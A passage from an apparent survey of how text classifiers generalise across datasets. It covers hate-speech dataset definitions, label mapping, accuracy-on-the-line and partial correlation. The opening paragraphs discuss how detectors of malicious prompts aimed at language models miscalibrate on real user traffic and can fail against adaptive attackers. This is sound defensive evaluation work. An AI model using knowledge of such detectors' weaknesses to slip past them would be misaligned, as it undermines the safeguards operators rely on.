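Real users may also write prompts unlike those in any of the datasets. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) set a linear classifier's threshold to flag 5% of the curated instructions in Dolly. The classifier then flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Some of its benign training examples came from Dolly, which probably gave Dolly's prompts unusually low scores and made the threshold too low. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that a threshold set on one dataset didn't transfer to another, and that its classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

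The average over 17 datasets may underestimate how well a classifier works for a company whose users mostly send short questions, and greatly overestimate it for one whose users paste in emails and tool output. Fomin recommends choosing datasets that cover different kinds of attack and formatting. A team could also weight the per-dataset results by how closely each dataset resembles its own traffic, though that requires judgment and a sample of the traffic.

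Like other cross-domain tests on existing text, leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a classifier handles a fixed shift in data, not how well it resists attackers who adapt. A classifier with no gap between in-domain and held-out performance could still fail against such attackers, so Fomin recommends separate adversarial testing before anyone relies on the classifier.

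## Offensive-language detection, where datasets define the label differently

A post that calls a stranger an idiot is offensive under almost any definition, but most definitions of hate speech exclude it. A classifier trained to detect one and tested on the other has to handle concept shift, a change in what the label means, as well as unfamiliar text. Researchers have published many datasets of hateful, abusive and offensive posts with overlapping labels, so this task is useful for measuring how much of a cross-domain drop in performance comes from differences in how the label is defined.

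### Definitions and keyword searches

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review of the field, defines hate speech as language that attacks people, or promotes hatred of them, because of an aspect of their identity, such as religion or sexual orientation. Offensive language is broader and includes plain rudeness and profanity. Abusive language is similar to offensive language but implies intent, and hate speech falls under both.

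Definitions of hate speech also vary. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions from ten organisations and platforms, and finds broad agreement that hate speech is hostile and targets a protected group, but much less on what else is required. For instance, the advocacy group Rights for Peace requires incitement, while the United Nations also includes "pejorative or discriminatory language".

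Annotators then apply the definition in their own way. In a widely used Twitter dataset by Davidson and colleagues, annotators marked 2,161 tweets in African American English as offensive or hateful because of the n-word, although the writers were using it informally among themselves.

Abuse is rare in random samples, so most teams search for it with keywords. Waseem and Hovy searched for slurs and terms about minorities, and ended up with many tweets about women in sport. The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) contains mostly political tweets. A lexicon search of its 14,100 tweets found only 55 matches for sexist terms and 567 for racist terms.

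Keyword searches also affect the negative examples. A classifier trained on OLID flagged 31% of the tweets that Davidson's annotators had labelled as neither hateful nor offensive, but 9% of the tweets labelled normal in a larger dataset by Founta and colleagues. Davidson's team collected its tweets with a hate lexicon, so even the harmless ones often contain profanity.

### Mapping many labels onto two

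To test a classifier trained on one dataset on another, researchers usually reduce all the labels to positive and negative, but their rules differ. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, counted hateful, offensive, abusive, racist and sexist tweets as positive. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, counted only hate speech as positive and treated offensive and abusive posts as negative. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, counted a post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a post labelled just "fearful" was positive.

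Davidson's dataset shows how much the rule matters. It has 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that are neither. The OLID classifier flagged 84%, 87% and 31% of these groups, which gives two very different results:

| Positive class | Share of tweets | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or offensive | 83% | 87% | 31% |
| Hateful only | 6% | 84% | 77% |

The classifier's decisions are the same in both rows. (Swamy and colleagues print a positive share of 77% for this dataset, but that figure leaves out the hateful tweets.)

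### Four Twitter datasets

Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each of four English Twitter datasets and tested it on all four. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Trained on | Waseem | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Yin and Zubiaga summarise this experiment as a drop of 2 to 30 points, and later papers repeat that range, but the full table ranges from a fall of 35 points (Waseem to Davidson) to a rise of 14 (OLID to Founta). The rise occurs because Founta is easy. A classifier trained on Founta scores 0.93 on it, so the OLID classifier still has a target drop of about 2 points.

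Waseem's dataset transfers worst. Only 17 of its original 1,972 racist tweets were still available for download, so the positive class consisted almost entirely of sexist tweets. On Davidson's dataset, the published accuracy and macro-F1 imply that the classifier trained on Waseem's data caught about half of the positives and wrongly flagged 11% of the negatives. That is poor performance for a detector of offensive language, but many of the tweets it missed may not have been sexist, in which case its predictions were correct under the definition it was trained on.

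Swamy and colleagues conclude that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts produce classifiers that generalise better. Yin and Zubiaga found one study with the opposite result and another with no clear effect. The evidence in the table comes mainly from Davidson's dataset, which also differs from the others in how its creators collected and labelled it.

### Topic or definition?

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, separate two causes of poor transfer. Task-formulation bias is a difference in definitions and annotation, and selection bias is a difference in topics and class shares. They trained BERT on 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or normal, then tested it on tweets from Founta and Waseem. Macro-F1 was about 0.90, which looks like excellent transfer until one separates the original classes:

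| Class in the test set | Tweets | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist (Waseem) | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 3,430 | 26% |
| Normal (Founta) | 53,851 | 96% |

Abusive tweets make up 72% of the positives and raise overall recall to 80%. If the four abusive classes were the same size, recall would be 54%. The Wikipedia label is close to Founta's definition of abuse but much broader than racism or sexism.

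To measure the effect of topic, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. Eleven of these, covering 54% of the comments, were specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and deleting articles. Removing the normal comments on these topics from the training data raised recall by 2 to 5 points on each abusive class and accuracy on normal tweets by 1 point, without lowering the in-domain score. Topic therefore matters, but its effect here is small compared with the 68-point gap between abusive and sexist tweets.

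The rest of the gap may have causes other than the difference in definitions. The classifier caught every sexist and racist tweet in the topic that consists mostly of swearing, but had trouble with subtler ones. The Wikipedia data also has few examples of some kinds of identity-based abuse. Indirect wording and scarce training examples would lower recall on sexist tweets even if both teams had used the same definition.

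Their experiments also help explain the disagreement about class shares. When they trained on equal numbers of toxic and normal comments instead of a one-to-ten ratio, the classifier caught more abuse but also wrongly flagged more normal tweets. Macro-F1 stayed at about 0.90, so reporting only this score can hide the effect.

Yin and Zubiaga report a similar pattern in other studies, where broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" transfer better than specific hate labels. They also warn against ranking models across these studies, because few of the studies use the same datasets.

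### Dataset effect and language effect

Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effects of changing dataset and changing language on a classifier's performance. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on OLID and tested it, without further training, on MLMA, a collection of English, French and Arabic posts found by searching for identity terms. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID, 0.431 on English MLMA, 0.366 on French and 0.254 on Arabic. They call the 36-point fall in English the dataset effect, because the language stays the same, and the further falls from English MLMA, 7 points for French and 18 for Arabic, the language effect. They conclude that most of the loss comes from the dataset, mainly from its different annotation standards.

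This subtraction assumes that changing datasets lowers macro-F1 by the same amount in all three languages. But macro-F1 depends on the share of offensive posts, which varies by dataset and language. At least 213 of OLID's 860 test tweets (25%) are offensive, as are about a third of the tweets in the whole dataset. In MLMA, the share is 88% in English, 80% in French and 73% in Arabic.

The classifier's recall on OLID was 67.9%, and its macro-F1 implies a false positive rate of about 10%. The table shows what it would score on MLMA, calculated from these two rates, if it recognised each class as well as it did on OLID. It also shows the score for a filter that flags everything and the best result Ren and colleagues got by training on OLID and MLMA together.

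| MLMA test set | Offensive | Reported macro-F1 | With OLID's error rates | Flagging everything | Best joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| French | 80% | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Arabic | 73% | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

In English, the change in the prevalence of offensive posts would by itself lower macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.61, so it may account for about half of the dataset effect. For a classifier that is wrong on 20% of each class, the same change would lower macro-F1 only from 0.78 to 0.68. The OLID classifier loses more because it misses offensive posts about three times as often as it flags harmless ones, and most posts in MLMA are offensive.

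Removing this effect leaves losses of 18 points in English, 32 in French and 47 in Arabic. The dataset effect is then 18 points, and the language effect is 14 for French and 29 for Arabic. For Arabic, language would matter more than the dataset, which reverses the paper's conclusion. The joint training results support this reading. The OLID classifier scores below joint training by 11 points in English, 27 in French and 43 in Arabic, and these gaps are close to target drops because they compare scores on the same test set. The split between dataset and language effects is approximate because prevalence and error rates interact, as they did in Verma's fake-news test.

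Ren and colleagues also conclude that the class balance of the target data determines how well a classifier generalises across languages, because joint training helped most in Arabic and least in English. But macro-F1 would be higher in Arabic even if error rates were the same in both languages, at 0.72 compared with 0.61 in English. The best joint scores have a similar spread, from 0.54 to 0.68.

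The remaining 18 points in English can't all be attributed to annotation standards either, because MLMA's posts also differ from OLID's in topic, and the mapping counts some posts as offensive that OLID's annotators might not have.

### Fourteen languages with similar class shares

Bokaei and colleagues mostly avoided the prevalence problem. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on hate speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. Between 47% and 52% of posts are hateful in 12 of the test sets, compared with 30% in Urdu and 63% in Spanish.

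Macro-F1 was between 75 and 96 when the training and test languages matched. A classifier trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, the same as one trained on Hindi. One trained on English scored 78 on French, compared with 94 for one trained on French. One trained on Chinese scored only 38 on Arabic, compared with 91 for one trained on Arabic. Giving every post the same label would score about 33 on a balanced test set, so the classifier trained on Chinese had learned almost nothing useful for Arabic.

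Across the 182 pairs of different languages, scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with linguistic similarity and 0.35 with overlap in collection periods. Differences in the amount of training data had a weaker correlation, −0.19. Bokaei and colleagues also read samples of the errors and found that explicit slurs and threats transferred even between distant languages, while sarcasm and historical allusions often didn't.

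The correlation with linguistic similarity is weaker evidence about language than it seems, because each language has only one dataset. The English, French, German and Spanish data come from one published collection and cover the same years, so transfer between them may be good partly because their labels and topics are similar. Bokaei and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly controlled for annotation schemes. With two datasets per language and matched class proportions, researchers could separate the effects that Ren and colleagues tried to isolate.

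### Embedding models on implicit hate

Methods that are nearly tied within one dataset can also differ greatly across datasets. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) studied hate expressed without slurs, for example through stereotypes or sarcasm. They fine-tuned embedding models on the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) and tested them on three other datasets, including ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities. LAHN is an earlier method designed for this task.

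| Model trained on IHC | Macro-F1 on IHC | Macro-F1 on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| LAHN, with RoBERTa | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4 | 63.4 |
| NV-Embed, an embedding model | 81.2 | 84.8 |

NV-Embed leads LAHN by less than 1 point on IHC and by 20 on ToxiGen. Its size (7 billion parameters) probably isn't the main reason, since Llama 3 is slightly larger and does no better than LAHN. But the LAHN scores come from its original paper, so the training conditions may differ. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of the test datasets in the embedding models' training documentation, which makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

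The datasets also define the positive class differently. In IHC, it is implicit hate, with explicit hate removed. In ToxiGen, it is any statement whose combined toxicity ratings exceed a cut-off. In SBIC, a set of social media posts, it is any post with an offensiveness score of at least 0.5, even if the post doesn't attack anyone's identity. DynaHate uses a hate label, but its annotators wrote posts to fool a classifier.

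When NV-Embed is trained on IHC instead of the target dataset, its score on the target drops by 2 points on ToxiGen, 10 on SBIC and 18 on DynaHate. The largest drop is on DynaHate, which has deliberately difficult posts, rather than on SBIC, whose label is furthest from hate, so a mismatched label is not the only thing that can lower a score.

### When a drop is not a failure to generalise

A classifier trained to detect sexism is correct, by its training labels, to ignore a racist joke. One can therefore object that a lower score under a different definition does not show a failure to generalise. As the λ term in the error bound implies, no classifier can fully satisfy two conflicting definitions, and one that applies its training definition less accurately might even score higher under the other.

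A moderation team can argue that the lower score is the one it will get in practice, because it has to enforce its own policy whatever the original annotators thought. This is a good reason to test under the team's policy, but a weaker reason to rely on a second public dataset, whose definition may differ from that policy as much as the first one's does.

Differing label definitions can't explain every drop in performance. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, labelled text from six language models under a single definition and tested only detectors whose stated definitions agreed with it. One of them, Google's Perspective, correctly classified 81.5% of the non-hateful text from GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of that from GPT-4. The proportion of hateful text can't explain this fall, because both figures cover only non-hateful text. The likely reason is profanity, which appeared in 17%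 of the non-hateful GPT-3.5 texts and 53% of the non-hateful GPT-4 texts.

The experiments by Girón and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the labelling rule alone matters. In their method, a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether the writer endorses the message. A small decision tree fitted to one dataset then uses the answers to classify the post. The answers don't depend on the training dataset, so replacing a tree fitted to the target dataset with one fitted to another dataset changes only the labelling rule.

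With Gemma 3 27B, the largest model they tested, this replacement lowers AUROC by 0.04 on average over the six shifts between three datasets. When they fine-tuned the same model directly on the posts, AUROC on the target dataset dropped by 0.09 on average. This suggests that much of the loss from fine-tuning comes from something other than the change in definition, such as reliance on particular words. But 0.04 probably underestimates the effect of the definition, because ten questions can't capture every difference between guidelines and AUROC may not change when one team is stricter than another.

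Girón and colleagues emphasise a different measure, relative AUROC, which is the AUROC on another dataset divided by the AUROC on the source dataset. By this measure, the checklist usually looks more robust than fine-tuning. But a low source score also raises the ratio. With the smallest model trained on their largest dataset, the checklist's relative AUROC averages 108% and fine-tuning's 99%, although fine-tuning has the higher AUROC on all four outside datasets.

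### Relabelling a sample and publishing the mapping

The most direct way to separate a change of label from a change of text is to have the same annotators relabel a sample from both datasets under one guideline. Suppose a classifier's balanced accuracy is 0.88 on the source and 0.70 on the target's original labels, but 0.82 after annotators relabel the target under the source guideline. Then 12 points of the 18-point drop come from the labels and 6 from the text. The relabelled source posts show how often the new annotators disagree with the original ones under the same guideline.

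A few hundred posts can be enough to detect a large effect. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) labelled about 200 Bangla posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The F1 of their best classifier fell from 91.4% on the benchmarks to 75.3% on the new posts, and to 63.4% on implicit hate. For a proportion near 75%, 200 posts give a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall fall is unlikely to be chance. The figure for implicit hate is less certain. They didn't relabel benchmark posts under the new guideline, so the 16-point fall could reflect a difference in how the label was defined as well as the difference in text.

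Publishing the label mapping takes almost no effort. A paper should list every original label, whether it counts as positive or negative, the number of posts with that label, and the share of them the classifier flagged. Readers can then work out the result under another mapping, as with Davidson's tweets above. Where a label such as "offensive" could reasonably count as positive or negative, researchers should report results for both mappings and check whether the same method scores best under both.

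## Whether in-domain scores predict scores elsewhere

A team can run an in-domain test on data it already has, but a cross-domain test needs labelled text from somewhere else and decisions about label mapping and class shares. If classifiers that score higher in-domain also score higher elsewhere, a team choosing the best of ten candidates can skip the cross-domain test. It will still pick the right classifier, though it won't know how far that classifier's score will fall.

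### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence for this argument comes from images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used more than 3,000 models to compare accuracy in and out of domain. For each pair of datasets, they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on the first dataset, varying the architecture, the settings and the amount of training data.
2. Score every model on held-out images from the first dataset and on images from the second.
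3. Plot each model as a point, with in-domain accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-domain accuracy on the vertical one.

For most pairs, the points lay close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-domain scores that the line explains.

| Training data | Outside test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
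| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, a separately built benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, animal photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The fits use axes rescaled with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy to a position on the standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Without the transform, the trend tends to curve because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

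Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other old methods fell on the same lines as deep networks. Training a model for longer or on more data only moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same pattern for text, using a rebuilt test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

A simple model shows how a line can arise. Suppose two classes are equally common and a linear classifier's scores are normally distributed within each. Its accuracy is Φ(s), where s is half the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation. If a new domain multiplies the distance by α and the standard deviation by γ for every classifier, each s becomes (α/γ)s, so the classifiers lie on a line with slope α/γ on probit axes. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when there are many features and the direction of the shift is independent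 of the classifiers.

The linear relationship fails in this model when the shift affects some features more than others. For example, on a new forum where swearing is friendly, scores would drop more for classifiers that rely more on swear words, and a single line might not fit them all.

### A tight line and a large drop

Suppose that a group of models lies exactly on this line:

Φ⁻¹(outside accuracy) = 0.8 · Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) − 0.42

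| In-domain accuracy | Outside accuracy | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 90% | 73% | 17 |
| 95% | 81% | 14 |

Every model scores 14 to 20 points lower out of domain, even though R² is 1 and the in-domain scores rank the models perfectly. Predicting the 73% out-of-domain score from a model's 90% in-domain score requires knowing the line that relates the two, and finding that line normally takes labelled target data.

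*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracies in and out of domain closely follow a line, the rates of agreement follow nearly the same one. A team could therefore estimate the line by running several networks on unlabelled target data, then use it to predict their accuracy on that data. When the accuracies fit a line poorly (an R² of 0.75 or less), the agreement rates fit one similarly poorly, so the team can tell when not to rely on the estimate.

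The line can also serve as a baseline for judging new methods. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as a model's height above it:

effective robustness = outside accuracy − outside accuracy predicted from the in-domain score

With the line above, a model that scores 90% in-domain and 77% outside has an effective robustness of 4 points, and one that scores 95% and 80% has an effective robustness of −1. The second model is still the better choice for a user, because it is right more often on the new data. The first is more interesting to a researcher, because it does better outside than its in-domain accuracy predicts.

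Effective robustness can rise when a change makes a model worse. If coin tosses replace a random half of the answers from the model that scored 90% in-domain and 73% outside, its scores fall to 70% and 61%. The line predicts 50% outside for a model that scores 70% in-domain, so the coin tosses have produced 11 points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues note that mixing in random answers puts models above the line.

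Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in outside accuracy that a method causes. In the coin-toss example it is −12 points. They found a real case in networks trained to resist adversarial edits. When these were tested on video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points and their relative robustness −8.5. Across the 204 image models in the study, most techniques gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped several models by 1 or 2 points, but it did not help all models.

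### Three patterns in text

Yuan and colleagues looked for similar lines on the BOSS text datasets. They varied the size of the model, the number of training steps, the number of training examples and the share of parameters that training could change. The plots of in-domain against outside scores fall into three patterns:

| Pattern as in-domain scores rise | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Outside scores rise in a straight line | Sentiment, named entities, most of toxicity |
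| Outside scores rise slowly, then quickly | Question answering |
| Outside scores fall, then rise | Mainly natural language inference |

The most common relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain scores is a straight line, which supports ranking models by in-domain score. The line has a slope below one, so a one-point gain in-domain comes with a gain of less than one point out of domain. The source drop, which is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score, therefore grows as models improve.

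Yuan and colleagues suggest that the other two patterns arise because models learn shortcuts first and the real task later. That is plausible, but their main example of the V shape is weak evidence for it. The models trained on MNLI score about 28% to 38% on ANLI, where guessing among three labels would get about 33%. When all the models score near chance, it is hard to infer from small differences what the better ones have learned.

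How researchers choose test examples can also bend a line. Taori and colleagues tested image models on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that the network ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among the better ones. A similar effect may contribute to the bend on AdversarialQA, where people wrote the questions to fool a model. It can't explain the bend on the other two question-answering sets, which aren't adversarial.

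In one pair of datasets, classifiers that score higher on Civil Comments tend to score lower on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that work on Civil Comments and that the adversarial edits in AdvCivil remove. A simpler explanation is that toxic comments seem to be rare in Civil Comments and common in AdvCivil, so a classifier that flags more comments would tend to lose accuracy on the first and gain it on the second. The trend may therefore mostly reflect how readily each classifier flags comments. Plotting balanced accuracy or AUROC instead of accuracy would help decide between the two explanations.

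### Which measurements predict outside accuracy

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 image networks and compared 172 pairs of datasets. Only some pairs showed a clear linear rise in out-of-domain accuracy as in-domain accuracy increased. On others, models with nearly the same in-domain accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different accuracies out of domain. On some pairs every model failed out of domain, and on others the two accuracies had no clear relationship. They never found that out-of-domain accuracy fell as in-domain accuracy rose, so they still recommend maximising in-domain accuracy.

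Text classifiers with nearly equal in-domain scores can also score differently out of domain. This happened with Fomin's malicious-prompt classifiers on held-out datasets and with McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs on the hard HANS pairs. When in-domain scores are this close, they can't be used to rank the classifiers elsewhere. Wenzel and colleagues add that the out-of-domain order of such models looks largely random from one pair of datasets to the next, so one can't simply learn which architecture to prefer.

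They also compared in-domain accuracy with other possible predictors:

- In-domain error was the best predictor among the measurements that need only one dataset.
- Calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy, did not predict accuracy outside when measured in-domain.
- Accuracy on artificially corrupted or adversarial images correlated with outside accuracy, but added little once in-domain accuracy was known.
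- Accuracy on other outside datasets was the strongest predictor of all.

The last result weakens the case for reporting only in-domain scores. A team that can label one outside dataset will probably learn more about how its classifier will score in a third domain from that dataset than from a better in-domain test.

In-domain scores seem to predict out-of-domain scores better when averaged over all the datasets. The nine architectures rank in almost the same order by average error in-domain and out of domain. But in-domain error ranges from 10% to 15%, while out-of-domain error ranges from 36% to 44%. Two architectures that tie at 12.4% in-domain differ by 2 points out of domain.

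### When better models do worse

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove this variation.

The line relating in-domain to out-of-domain accuracy can even slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which region was a shortcut to the label, with label noise set to 50%. Among networks that had memorised their whole training set, those with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower out-of-domain accuracy. Without the label noise, the line sloped upwards as usual.

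A classifier can memorise a wrong label only by using features that have nothing to do with the class, such as an odd word in a mislabelled post. These features may do little harm in-domain, but if their distribution shifts, they push many predictions towards the wrong class. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the resulting error can grow with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. In their simulations, more training data raised in-domain accuracy but lowered out-of-domain accuracy, because at a fixed noise rate the added data also contained more wrong labels to memorise.

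Text classifiers could meet the same conditions, since annotators disagree about hate speech and large models can memorise small training sets. But noise in half the labels is extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues tested only images and synthetic data. Among networks that had not fully memorised the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early, higher in-domain scores still went with higher out-of-domain scores, though the relationship was weaker.

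A more general objection is that benchmarks with a strong linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy may leave out the shifts that matter. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the linear relationship disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined have this relationship, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing resistance to shortcuts.

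Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs in one dataset include a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on any hospital's treated patients but miss the untreated ones. The article reports that the researchers also found shortcuts in the text of Civil Comments.

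Salaudeen and colleagues are right that a benchmark can only reveal failures that its test data trigger. Their advice to prefer benchmarks without a linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain scores suits research on shortcuts, but following it would give a misleading picture of ordinary use. Choosing BOSS's test sets for their large drops has a similar effect. If the shift a company faces resembles those that produce the linear relationship, the in-domain ranking is useful to it.

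A positive correlation between in-domain and outside scores can also hide a negative one on part of the outside data. Suppose model A scores 90% on the ordinary half of an outside test set and 60% on the unusual half, while model B scores 80% and 66%. A wins overall, 75% to 73%, but loses on the unusual half. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets like this and found some that cover over half of the outside data. Their subsets are semantically coherent, which matters because anyone could assemble such a subset from random errors by picking the examples that better models get wrong. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients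 at another.

### Partial correlation, step by step

One outside test set might still be enough if models that do well on it also do well on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from one natural language inference dataset, either SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on seven other datasets throughout training. They removed sentence pairs labelled neutral, leaving two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

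Simply correlating the scores on two outside sets would be misleading. As a model learns the task, its scores tend to rise everywhere, so almost any two sets will appear to agree. Partial correlation removes the part that in-domain progress explains:

1. Save the model at several points in training, and score each checkpoint in-domain and on both outside sets.
2. For each outside set, fit a curve that predicts its score from the in-domain score.
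3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The remainder, or residual, shows how much better or worse the checkpoint did than its in-domain score would suggest.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

In a made-up example with straight-line predictions, the four checkpoints might look like this:

| In-domain | Set 1, actual | Set 1, predicted | Residual | Set 2, actual | Set 2, predicted | Residual |
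|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 63 | 64 | −1 |

The scores on the two sets have a correlation of 0.85, but the residuals have a correlation of −1, so a checkpoint that does better than expected on one set always does worse than expected on the other.

The correction can also greatly weaken a strong correlation. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), a geometric property of language models' internal representations has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the models' loss on unfamiliar computer code, but the partial correlation is 0.12. The paper concludes that in-distribution loss is the better predictor.

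### One outside test set can't stand in for another

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent sign in the partial correlations. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Neither larger models nor a different training set produced a clear trend. The scores of the largest model in each family, after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, also show how much depends on the test set:

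| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, in-domain | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

How well OPT-30B appears to transfer depends on the test set. It scores 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7%, no better than guessing, on PAWS, an adversarial set of sentence pairs with scrambled words. Which model scores higher also depends on the test set. OLMo2-32B leads OPT-30B by 20 points on PAWS but trails it by 16 on SciTail. Each score is a mean of three runs, and the models' 2-point difference on MNLI is well within the variation between runs.

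The partial correlations are weaker evidence than this table. The OPT models score within about 4 points of chance on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI, so their residuals there are probably mostly noise, and a correlation with noise can have either sign. Also, comparing checkpoints from one training run shows whether a model improves on two sets at the same time, but not whether a finished model that beats another on one set also beats it on the other.

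The experiment covers one task, with fine-tuning on at most 128 examples and models of up to 32 billion parameters from older families. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data. Fine-tuning on a full dataset might give steadier results.

### How large an in-domain lead has to be

Even where a line exists, it may not settle a close contest. Suppose that each extra point in-domain brings 0.7 points outside on average, and that outside scores vary around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance that the in-domain leader also wins outside depends on its lead:

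| In-domain lead | Expected lead outside | Chance of also winning outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.7 points | 60% |
| 3 points | 2.1 points | 77% |
| 5 points | 3.5 points | 89% |
| 10 points | 7 points | 99% |

R² depends on which models are in the plot. With this line, it is 0.92 when the models' in-domain scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 0.11 when it is 1 point. Miller et al. and Yuan et al. both included models with little training, which widens the range of scores and raises R². Papers that propose a new method usually compare it with methods that score within a point or two of it. FAID's detector scored 2 points higher than RoBERTa in-domain but 10 points lower on essays.

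An in-domain ranking is therefore useful for discarding weak candidates from one family of models, provided that earlier models with higher in-domain scores also scored higher out of domain on a similar shift. In the example above, a team with twenty candidates could drop those more than 5 points behind the leader and compare the rest on two or three labelled out-of-domain datasets. The team would need those datasets anyway to measure how well the winner performs out of domain, since cross-domain scores tend to follow the difficulty of the target domain more closely than the in-domain score.

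## Classifiers in use and checks on new data

Even a good collection of outside test sets only approximates the text a classifier will process once people use it. Some researchers come closer to real use by taking a kind of classifier with a high published score and testing it on text its makers didn't collect.

### Political leaning on Twitter

By 2012, several papers had reported that software could tell Republican from Democratic Twitter users with over 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, pointed out that the users in those papers were mostly politicians and people who announce their party. They collected three groups: 397 politicians, 1,837 "active" users who state a political side in their profile, and 262 "modest" users who sometimes discuss politics but don't declare a side. They trained and tested a classifier within each group,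 and accuracy was 91% for politicians, 84% for active users and 68% for modest users.

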